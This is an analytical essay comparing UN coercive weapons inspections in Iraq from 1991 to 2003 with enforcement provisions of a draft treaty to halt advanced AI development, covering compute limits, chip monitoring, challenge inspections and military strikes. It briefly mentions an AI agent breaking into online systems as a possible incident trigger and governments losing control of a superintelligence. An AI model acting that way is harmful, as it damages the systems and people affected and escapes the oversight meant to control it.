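# Coercive Inspections Backed by Force: What Iraq from 1991 to 2003 Shows About Policing an AI Moratorium

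## What are coercive inspections, and how did Iraq come under them?

A coercive inspection is one that a state accepts because refusal brings punishment, up to military attack. The main modern case is Iraq. After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. They worked there until the invasion of March 2003, except for a gap of almost four years. The fullest draft treaty for a worldwide halt to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, cites the episode as a precedent.

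### Inspection by agreement and inspection under threat

Most weapons inspectors work largely by consent of the state they inspect. The state signs a treaty, negotiates what the inspectors may see, and declares the sites and materials that the treaty covers. The standard example is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency can in theory demand a "special inspection" of something a state has not declared. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, finds only two minor attempts to use this power, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and considers it practically forfeited because such a demand touches a state's sovereignty and could cause a major crisis. Agency staff prefer an informal "transparency visit", which both sides can describe as voluntary.

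Robert Kelley was an engineer on the South African visits of 1993 and a deputy leader of the nuclear inspections in Iraq. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear devices in secret and then invited the IAEA to look at places it had no legal duty to show. Checking what it said about the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, and checking its uranium accounts took hundreds more. Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections alone in Iraq took roughly 3,000 person-days between 1991 and 1995, not counting support staff.

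Iraq had been under ordinary safeguards since the 1970s. IAEA inspectors visited the facilities that Iraq declared, and Iraq built a weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA did not know that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing refined uranium ore, but US intelligence did, and US aircraft bombed the plant on the third night of the war. Inspection by agreement takes few resources when the host wants to prove its innocence, but it can miss a great deal otherwise.

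Charles Duelfer, who became deputy head of the UN inspectorate in 1993, insists in *Coercive Disarmament in Iran* that the new inspections in Iraq were not arms control at all, because Iraq never volunteered for them and accepted them as one of the conditions of a ceasefire. The distinction is less clear in law than in politics, because Iraq did give its signed consent to everything that followed, though under duress.

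Scholars who study threats call this compellence, the use of a threat to make someone do something. Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop someone from doing something. A parking firm that puts up a warning about wheel clamps is deterring drivers. If a driver ignores the warning and the firm clamps his car until he pays, it is practising compellence. But he will pay only if he believes the firm will then remove the clamp. That belief depends on assurance, the promise that punishment will stop, or not come, if the threatened party complies. A driver who has heard that this firm takes the money and leaves the clamp on will refuse to pay and try to remove it himself.

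Assurances are hardest to give when the ruler being threatened fears for his own survival. The political scientist Alexander George listed three things a coercing state may want its opponent to do: stop short of a goal, undo something already done, or change its government. Jon Alterman, in a chapter of Art and Cronin's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), doubts that anyone could coerce a regime like Iraq's into changing its government, because leaders who expect to die if they lose power face no worse penalty for refusing. Jessica Mathews argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002), the collection that popularised the phrase "coercive inspections", that Iraq had no reason to comply unless it believed the United States would not attack while inspections were working.

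### The bargain of April 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and four days later the UN Security Council imposed sweeping trade sanctions. A coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, then fought a 100-hour ground war. The Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms that ended the war. It passed on 3 April by 12 votes to one, with Cuba opposed and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining.

Iraq had to accept, unconditionally, the destruction or removal of all its chemical and biological weapons and the related agents, components, laboratories and factories. The same applied to ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and the plants that made or repaired them. Iraq also had to give up any nuclear weapons work and hand all weapon-usable nuclear material to the IAEA for custody and removal. It had to promise never to rebuild any of this and accept monitoring with no end date. Shorter-range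 missiles stayed legal, so inspectors had to police a range limit in a missile industry that could keep operating, which is harder than enforcing a total ban.

The timetable was short, and nobody had designed the arrangement to last a decade. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of everything on the list. The UN Secretary-General then had until day 45 to present a plan for the inspections, and the inspectors had 45 days from its approval to carry it out. Kelley recalls that the inspectors presumed the work could take as little as 90 days. Duelfer, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), adds that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, expected a few visits followed by a certificate, much as in the IAEA inspections he knew. Other governments also took a short-term view, according to Duelfer. Many assumed that Saddam's regime would soon fall anyway.

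Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, accepted the resolution on 6 April in a letter that also called it "unjust", according to *War in Persian Gulf area ends; Iraq accepts UN cease-fire* (1991). The president of the UN Security Council replied that Iraq had met the condition and that the formal ceasefire was in effect.

Iraq had to declare its weapons programmes within days, and its declarations were incomplete. On 18 April it listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme. Its nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA had been inspecting before the war.

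### Who inspected what, and with what rights

The Council created a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the chemical, biological and missile work. It gave the nuclear work to the IAEA's director general personally, and he set up an Action Team outside the agency's normal structure that reported to him and to the Council. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, explains this arrangement in an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. He says the IAEA's governing bodies could not run such intrusive operations, and the work would expose inspectors to bomb designs, which an agency with staff from all over the world had reason to avoid.

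He also points to sovereignty. The preamble of Resolution 687 affirms Iraq's sovereignty and territorial integrity, which fits oddly with the rest of the text, and the Council did not want a technical agency deciding when to override that sovereignty. So only UNSCOM could designate undeclared sites for inspection, even when the suspected activity was nuclear. The Action Team also relied on UNSCOM for vehicles, radios and medics, and had to send its requests for surveillance flights through New York. Kelley describes friction between the two as common but not debilitating.

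The resolution itself contains little about access beyond "urgent, on-site inspection". The detail is in letters that the United Nations and Iraq exchanged in May 1991, which gave the inspectors the right to:

- enter and leave Iraq freely, and move around inside it without advance notice;
- inspect any site, above or below ground, and any number of sites at once;
- demand and copy any relevant record, remove or photograph relevant items, and interview people;
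- take samples of any kind and send them abroad for analysis;
- photograph from the air, and install monitoring equipment wherever they chose.

Iraq had to provide premises free of charge and keep the inspectors safe. It had no say over their nationality, their equipment or how long they stayed. Kelley thinks no nuclear inspectors had held such rights since Germany in 1945. In practice, the inspections were milder than the text allowed. Teams nearly always agreed on some times and places with the Iraqis to get the work done. The inspectors drove themselves and did not have to announce a destination, but Iraqis followed them by car and radioed their direction ahead.

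### Embargo, ceasefire and armed force

Three kinds of pressure backed those rights. The embargo was the one Iraq felt every day. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament tasks and had approved a scheme for war compensation. This was the main assurance in the bargain, but partial compliance earned Iraq no automatic relief, and any of the five permanent members could veto the Council's agreement.

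Sales to Iraq came under a vaguer rule. Food and medicine were exempt, and the Council would review the restrictions on other civilian goods every 60 days, based on the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", including its compliance with all the other resolutions about Kuwait. Even if Iraq disarmed completely, it had no firm promise of normal trade.

The ceasefire was the second source of pressure on Iraq. Duelfer emphasises that because Iraq got a ceasefire and not a peace treaty, the coalition could resume military action if Iraq did not comply. The coalition sometimes did so, but the ceasefire's text gives less support for this than Duelfer's account suggests. The ceasefire took effect when Iraq notified its acceptance. No clause provides that a later breach would cancel it, or settles whether the Council or individual governments would decide that a breach had occurred. The Council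 undertook only to take "such further steps as may be required".

Allied forces already in the region also made threats to bomb Iraq easier to believe. In April 1991 the allies sent more than 20,000 soldiers into northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. In August 1992 the United States and Britain barred Iraqi aircraft from flying over southern Iraq. Alterman suspects this was meant more to guard Iraq's neighbours than to protect the Shiite population there. Neither deployment began as support for inspectors, but they kept US and British aircraft and troops within reach.

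### Main events, 1991 to 2003

The entries below up to February 1998 follow a United Nations chronology. The source for September 1998 is UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, and the source for the end of UNSCOM and the creation of its successor is the Washington Institute, a US think tank.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1991 | The Security Council passes Resolution 687 and Iraq accepts it. |
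| September 1991 | Iraq holds a nuclear team in a car park for four days over documents that it has seized. |
| March 1992 | Iraq declares 89 more missiles and says that it secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991. |
| January 1993 | Iraq bars UNSCOM's aircraft; US, British and French air raids follow, and Iraq backs down. |
| August 1995 | Hussein Kamel, former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defects; Iraq admits to much more biological work. |
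| November 1997 | Iraq orders UNSCOM's American staff out; most inspectors leave for about a week. |
| February 1998 | The UN Secretary-General signs a deal that opens eight "presidential sites" to inspectors. |
| September 1998 | The Security Council condemns Iraq's decision to suspend cooperation with UNSCOM. |
| December 1998 | UNSCOM withdraws, and the United States and Britain bomb Iraq. |
| December 1999 | The Council creates a successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC); France, Russia and China abstain. |
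| November 2002 | The Council passes Resolution 1441, and UNMOVIC begins inspections in Iraq. |
| March 2003 | The inspectors leave and a US-led coalition invades. |

### What an AI halt would forbid

Under an AI halt, inspectors would look for computing power instead of nerve gas or missiles. Developers create a modern AI system in a training run, during which computers adjust billions of numbers inside a program until it performs well on huge quantities of text and other data. The computers use AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations at once. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply power and cooling. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Superintelligence means AI that would far outperform the best humans at nearly every mental task.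 An AI moratorium, or halt, is an enforced international ban on developing AI beyond a set level. In practice, this would mean forbidding training runs above a certain number of FLOP and monitoring the chips and data centres that could carry them out.

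## How would inspections and force police a halt to AI development?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, has drafted a treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer its numbers as best guesses in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and concede that the political will to sign such a treaty does not yet exist. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which could take new decisions only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and coordinate inspections.

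### The limits on training and chips

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a low limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models trained above the limit. They chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because algorithms improve every year, so the same amount of computation produces more capable models. Many older models are already public and nobody can recall them, so a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to any further training of those models.

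Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal but monitored. The developer must report the run in advance, with its code, data and estimated size. US and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need permission.

Outsiders cannot count a computer's operations from a distance, so the draft also controls the chips. Under Article V, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the state has declared and inspectors can reach. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

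The number 16 comes from a calculation about time. An H100 working at half its top speed in a low-precision number format performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate they need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with 16 uninspected chips could therefore stray into the monitored range, but would find the forbidden range very slow going. Larger clusters get there much faster, as the draft's own estimates show:

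| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered all clusters this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | year 2 |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the treaty text. Article V gives states 120 days to find every covered cluster, move it into a declared facility and submit a register, but the appendix allows two years to find the smallest clusters.

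### Inspectors inside the declared data centres

Under Article VII, states accept continuous on-site verification of how they use their declared chips. Developers could still run finished models (inference), but the same chips can also be used for training. Inspectors would have to tell inference from training in a working data centre, as UNSCOM had to tell legal missiles from illegal ones in Iraq.

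The draft suggests several methods and leaves the choice to the Technical Body. Inspectors could live on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators could declare what each chip is doing, and inspectors could rerun some of those jobs to see whether the results match. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would hinder training but still allow inference. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and inspectors must check that they stay off.

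Military and intelligence data centres would have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors than other data centres. Scher and colleagues think this would make the treaty easier to accept, but worry that other members would consider it unfair.

In return, members may keep and buy AI chips, while states outside the coalition could normally buy neither the chips nor the machines that make them. A member that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving.

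### A suspected data centre, from tip-off to strike

Suppose a technician in a member state other than the United States or China reports that an old aluminium smelter holds 10,000 H100-equivalents that the government has not declared. A smelter is a plausible site because it has the heavy power lines that a data centre needs, and Scher and colleagues want inspectors to check smelters for that reason.

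Article X forbids retaliation against the technician and has other members offer asylum. The Technical Body must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Each government would also verify compliance itself, using satellites and other intelligence, and members promise not to interfere with that surveillance or hide things from it.

A member that takes the report seriously can first ask for an explanation under Article XI. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to clarify. By then the smelter could have completed a forbidden run, since 10,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. But the drafters set that ceiling below the level they expect to be dangerous, and a run a hundred times larger would take the same chips almost four months. So the deadlines are too long to prevent a first violation but leave time to interrupt a much larger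 run.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, a challenge inspection can follow, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Executive Council must approve it by consensus, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision. Once the Council calls for the inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the state that requested the inspection and the state being inspected must agree to the inspectors. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes that limit.

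Iraq had no such veto or cap, and UNSCOM could designate a site without a vote. The draft's procedure is closer to that of a treaty between equals, which makes sense given the states that would have to sign it.

If the inspectors find the chips, the Council can order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Article XII describes them as a last resort and requires them to be necessary and proportionate. Measures such as trade or financial sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first, except in an emergency.

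Article XII lists the articles whose violation can justify force, but it omits Article X, which requires states to admit challenge inspectors. Refusing to admit them would therefore not, on its own, be grounds for a strike. In January 1993, by contrast, air raids followed when Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft.

The hidden chips would still violate Article V. But Article XII covers activities "aimed at" superintelligence, and the draft presumes that aim only when someone breaks the training limits of Article IV. A government that wanted to bomb the smelter would need evidence of what the chips were doing, which the inspectors at the gate were supposed to gather. The government would probably argue that nobody hides 10,000 chips for an innocent purpose.

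Any member may take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", which the draft does not define, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. Oddly, one government could decide alone to bomb the smelter, although sending inspectors there would require the agreement of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will lead members to wait for a ruling, but accept that no treaty can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security is at stake.

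The article restricts what the attacker may do. The attacker must publish a statement that names the targets, sets the conditions for stopping, and commits it to stop once they are met. It may not use the action as a pretext for changing the regime or taking territory. The attack must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, or when the targeted state verifiably gives up or destroys the chips. Other members promise not to retaliate. These terms are the draft's main assurance to a threatened government. Resolution 687 contained no comparable assurance for Iraq.

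The assurance depends on the review behind it. The Council's consensus rule seems to apply to its findings, in which case the Council could not condemn the United States or China for a strike without that country's own vote. If the smelter is in one of those two countries, that country could also veto the inspection, because the draft does not require a Council member to stand aside when the suspected site is its own. The other country would then have only its own intelligence and the threat of attacking a nuclear-armed state.

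### How the draft uses Iraq

The draft mentions Iraq in only three sentences, as a precedent for Article XII. Scher and colleagues describe an international response to Iraq's "nuclear noncompliance" in the 1990s. They write that UNSCOM was set up to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons, and that noncompliance with its inspections eventually led to Operation Desert Fox, the US and British bombing of December 1998. The other examples in the notes, all from Iran, are UN sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberweapon that destroyed uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and US airstrikes of June 2025.

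The word "nuclear" is a mistake, or at least careless, since the nuclear file belonged to the IAEA's Action Team and not to UNSCOM.

The more serious problem is that the passage ends with the Desert Fox bombing. UNSCOM never went back to Iraq afterward, and its successor had been inspecting for only a few months when a US-led coalition invaded. Someone who knew only the draft's account could think the story ended with the bombing, and might assume that it had enforced the inspections.

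Scher and colleagues do not claim that it did. They state at the start that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, and that it may not achieve the intended result. The example meets that standard, because two governments did bomb a state over its treatment of inspectors. But the commentary on Article XII calls deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". A deterrent has to change what the threatened state does, and showing that governments once carried out a threat does not prove that it will.

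It is also surprising that the notes on on-site verification and challenge inspections do not mention Iraq. They draw on the IAEA's safeguards, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, all of which states negotiated and joined by choice. UNSCOM is a closer comparison for a government that does not want inspectors and lets them in under threat.

### Other views on enforcement

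The first sentence of the MIRI draft cites a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky had already argued for using force in a TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which called for shutting down all large computing clusters and capping the computing power anyone may use for training, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. It said that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

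The MIRI draft is milder than Yudkowsky's proposal in that it lets large data centres keep running old models and puts sanctions and diplomacy before strikes. But it goes further in that Article XII applies to members too, while Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes concerns countries outside the agreement.

Other proposals do not rely on military force. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and help spread the benefits of AI. The agency would first check whether companies had published what they promised, and later carry out physical audits of data centres. Belfield argues that inspectors can monitor the enormous amounts of equipment and electricity needed to train the largest models, in response to critics who had objected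 that AI is software and cannot be inspected like uranium.

His agency would enforce its standards through the chip supply. A state without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. This would be a real penalty because many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide. The penalty would be weaker for a country with its own chip industry or effective smuggling networks, and China has both. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

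Belfield's agency would promote the most advanced AI and try to make its development safe, rather than halt it. Most governments would therefore have less reason to cheat, and the agency could more easily manage without force. For the same reason, his plan cannot show how to enforce a ban.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that even a ban would need much enforcement. They start from the assumption behind many calls for an AI race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, racing invites attack by rivals, risks losing control of the system, and would give whoever controls it dangerous power at home. Well-informed governments should then prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected others to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma,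 in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative example, two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one in nine. With these payoffs, the halt could survive even if inspectors missed a great deal. They quote Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes and reply that, once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

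The outcome depends on those payoffs, though, and the same paper gives an example with the opposite result. A US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence will still race if it believes that holding back leaves a 20% chance of China building one, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control. Fear can replace enforcement only among governments that share the fear and expect restraint from each other. Scher and colleagues want military action available for the remaining cases, where a government wrongly thinks that superintelligence would benefit it.

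The two positions are closer than they look, because Katzke and Futerman also rely on the danger of war to make states comply. Katzke and Futerman would leave the threat implicit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave it implicit, as similar agreements often do, but they prefer to write it into the treaty so that everyone knows when it applies.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

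Official talks were far from this stage. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House, using Trump's preferred term for AI, described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". China's State Council used almost the same words but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither text commits either side to limit training or admit inspectors.

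In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that work on the dialogue had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he expected the two sides to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. They would also compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in charge of the technology.

Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country.

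Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their treaty. The second stage includes secure communication channels between senior US and Chinese officials, and the third includes negotiations on training limits and trials of ways to verify them. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official also quoted by VOA, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

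## How did threats win inspectors access from 1991 to 1996?

The bombing of December 1998, which the MIRI draft cites, came after more than seven years of disputes over access. Iraq gave way at least partly in most of the earlier disputes, and only once, in January 1993, did foreign aircraft bomb it before it yielded. Inspectors needed a threat to secure even their basic rights. UN officials sent Iraq the draft letters on access on 6 May 1991, and Iraq rejected them as an infringement of its sovereignty. According to Jonathan Tucker, who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, Iraq signed eight days later under heavy pressure from the Security Council and an implicit threat of renewed war (*Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, 1996).

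### The calutrons and Resolution 707

In late June 1991 IAEA inspectors were looking for calutrons, giant electromagnets that separate isotopes by weight and can enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq loaded several onto flatbed trucks at its nuclear research centre and drove them to a barracks at Abu Ghraib. The inspectors glimpsed them on the way, but Iraq kept the team out of the barracks until the trucks had gone. US satellites then found the trucks at a military transport depot in Fallujah, and UNSCOM's headquarters sent the location to the team over a secure link. Tucker writes that the inspectors arrived just as the trucks were leaving and chased them, and that Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads. The calutrons later came under international control.

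The Council responded only with words. It deplored the refusal and sent Ekéus and Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, to Baghdad, where Iraq promised inspectors immediate access and the right to stop vehicles in transit. On 15 August the Council passed Resolution 707, which found Iraq in "material breach" (serious violation) of the ceasefire terms and demanded full disclosure without delay. The resolution also ordered Iraq to halt almost all nuclear work and affirmed that UN aircraft could fly and land anywhere in the country.

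Resolution 687 had not settled the consequences of a breach, and the new wording implied that the war could resume. Duelfer argues in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq* that Baghdad learned the opposite. It had blocked inspectors without being attacked and could see US forces leaving the region. Three weeks later it blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters.

### Four days in a car park

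In September the IAEA sent a team of 45, the first to look for documents. David Kay, an American, led it, and Robert Gallucci, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, went too. The inspectors had held practice runs in another country, according to The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper. They also knew where to look, because a recent defector had identified the building and even the room, a Pentagon official said in the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

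On Monday 23 September the inspection team entered the first building at short notice. Iraq had already removed many of the papers, but the team found records of nuclear weapons work. Iraqi officials took some of the documents and microfiches back by force, and the IAEA did not recover them.

The next day the team collected a second set of documents, including material on weapon design, and refused to hand it over. Iraq would not let the inspectors leave with it, and armed guards surrounded them in the car park.

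In a letter to the Council that day, Iraq (1991) objected that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. Foreign governments would have learned from a list of names who worked on the bomb. But the May letters allowed inspectors to copy any relevant record, and the Council's president repeated that UNSCOM alone decided which documents were relevant.

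While they waited, the inspectors reported findings to the US State Department by satellite telephone and hid papers in their clothing to get them out. Meanwhile, the Los Angeles Times' *Dogged Nuclear Inspectors in Global Spotlight* (1991) described the United States and Iraq as moving closer to armed confrontation, and Iraq (1991) complained of US aircraft in its airspace on 24 and 25 September. The Council's president threatened enforcement action by member states.

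After four days Iraq dropped its demand for the papers and asked instead for an inventory of what the inspectors were taking. Kay signed an agreement on how to prepare one, and the soldiers withdrew, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors*. The team left with 25,000 pages, 19 hours of videotape and more than 700 rolls of film. Kay later told reporters that when the war began, Iraq had been within 12 to 18 months of building a nuclear bomb and had more than 5,000 people in the programme.

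This was probably the inspectors' best result from any standoff, in large part because they already had the evidence. In other standoffs, each day spent waiting at a closed door helped Iraq, but a day in the car park gave Iraq no chance to destroy what the team was holding. The inventory did help Iraq, though, by showing it what evidence the team had. Tucker found that Iraqi officials shaped their declarations to match what they thought the inspectors knew.

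The telephone calls also caused trouble for the inspectors. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, called Kay a CIA agent, and the United Nations apologised for the inspectors' reports to Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Iraq was still accusing other inspectors of the same thing a year later.

### The other confrontations

The dates in this table come mainly from a United Nations chronology, with details from Tucker and Duelfer.

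| What Iraq refused | What others threatened or did | How long it took | What inspectors got | What they conceded or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **June 1991:** access to the calutrons | Council criticism and a mission to Baghdad | About two weeks, to 5 July | The calutrons, and a promise of immediate access | No formal concession |
| **September 1991:** use of UN helicopters | Council demands to accept Resolution 707 | 18 days | Their own helicopters | Advance notice of flights, for safety |
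| **October 1991:** long-term monitoring | Repeated Council criticism; the embargo stayed | Just over two years | Monitoring with no end date | A promise in 1994 to respect Iraq's security and "dignity" |
| **April 1992:** surveillance flights, with a hint that the pilot might be in danger | A Council statement the next day | Days | An assurance that Iraq would not attack the flights | No formal concession |
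| **July 1992:** the Agriculture Ministry | A finding of "material" breach, then a threat of force | 17 days (Tucker) or about three weeks (UN) | A search of the building | Papers that Iraq had probably removed |
| **January 1993:** UNSCOM's own aircraft | Two warnings, then US, British and French air raids | 11 days from the first warning | Flights resumed | No formal concession |
| **June 1993:** cameras at two missile test stands | A warning of "serious consequences" | Weeks | The cameras | No formal concession |
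| **October 1994:** all cooperation, unless the oil embargo ended | US troop deployments and Resolution 949 | Weeks | Work resumed | No formal concession |
| **March 1996:** immediate entry to five sites | A Council statement | Up to 17 or 18 hours a site | Entry | A smaller search party at one ministry, and probably evidence |
| **June 1996:** four of six sites | Resolution 1060, a further statement and a visit by Ekéus | 12 days | A written promise of access everywhere | Special rules for "sensitive" sites |
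| **July 1996:** a road to a site | The Council summoned Iraq's envoy | 5 days | A visit arranged with Aziz | The normal inspection procedure |
| **November 1996:** export of missile engine parts for analysis | A Council statement | About three months | The parts | No formal concession |

US Secretary of State James Baker called Iraq's behaviour a "cheat-and-retreat policy" after the car park siege. Typically, Iraq refused a demand, the Council's president issued a warning, and the United States or its allies threatened force or moved forces. Iraq then conceded part of what it had refused, and later refused something else. It accepted Resolution 707 in September 1991 but rejected the monitoring plans in October. Five months after the air raids of January 1993, it refused to allow the cameras.

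The disputes often involved neither force nor an open threat of it. One or the other played a part in the car park standoff, the Agriculture Ministry dispute, the air raids and the troop movements of October 1994. Iraq also made concessions in disputes where the Council only issued statements, though it may have remembered earlier threats.

### What Iraq could do with the time

The Agriculture Ministry siege began with a tip that the building held documents on Iraq's missiles. The threat of force eventually got the inspectors in, but too late for the search to serve its purpose. Their findings were consistent with Iraq having removed items during the siege.

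An eighteen-hour delay may have given Iraq enough time to destroy evidence at the Ministry of Irrigation. On 8 March 1996, Iraq stopped a 43-member inspection team from entering the building. The inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who came and went until Ekéus and Aziz agreed that a smaller group could search it. Inside, they found a burning incinerator, and Duelfer admitted that any incriminating papers had probably gone. Iraq's UN ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, replied that "every building has some kind of smoke coming out," according to Tucker.

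Nobody could show what had burned, or whether the building had ever held anything. After a delay like that, an empty building was evidence of neither guilt nor innocence, so the delay also hurt Iraq if it had nothing to hide.

Iraq gained time even when it did not formally refuse an inspection. It insisted on 15 hours' notice to stand down its air defences before a UN helicopter flight. Inspectors tried to disguise their destination by reserving a large block of airspace, but this still warned anyone with something to hide inside it. Duelfer thinks perhaps a handful of the hundreds of "no notice" inspections were a real surprise.

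Iraq could also move bulky items. Ekéus told reporters in June 1996 that Iraq had admitted keeping material on trucks before August 1995. The trucks drove off around the country when inspectors came near and returned after the team left, according to the United Nations briefing (1996).

### The June 1996 rules for sensitive sites

The disputes of 1996 were harder to settle because UNSCOM had changed its targets. After Hussein Kamel's defection exposed how much Iraq had withheld, Ekéus began to investigate the organisations he believed were hiding it. These included the Republican Guard, an elite military force, and the Special Republican Guard, which protected the regime. Some of these organisations also guarded Saddam and his family, so inspectors looking for missile parts were asking to enter the bases of the forces responsible for his safety.

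Between 10 and 16 June a team tried to search six such sites, but Iraq refused it entry to four. Iraqi troops aimed anti-aircraft missiles at UNSCOM's helicopters. On 12 June the Council demanded access in Resolution 1060, but Iraq turned the team away again the next day. Tucker saw this as a new kind of defiance, because Iraq had previously delayed inspections but not rejected them outright.

The Council sent Ekéus to Baghdad, where he told Aziz that the Council would not accept a refusal and that refusing would have serious repercussions. On 20 June he proposed that Iraq accept the Council's resolutions. Iraqi officials did not want to endorse texts that condemned their own government, so he drafted a shorter statement, which Iraq signed on 22 June.

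In the agreement, Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to every site the inspectors chose. UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate security concerns", which Ekéus said did not include hiding banned items. Both sides would work towards a report that Iraq had met its obligations, which could lead to the end of the oil embargo. Iraq also accepted for the first time that UNSCOM could properly investigate its methods of concealment.

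Ekéus then issued separate rules for inspecting a small number of "sensitive" sites. Iraq identified these as belonging to its two Republican Guard forces, its general intelligence and general security services, and the Special Security Organization, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996). Ekéus later told Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war that inspectors accepted some delay before entering, but controlled the entrances and exits and watched from helicopters. In the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, he recalls that every Council member except the United States and Britain welcomed the rules. Blix recalls in the same volume that Washington and some others, as well as the Iraqis, saw the rules as limiting rights the Council had already granted.

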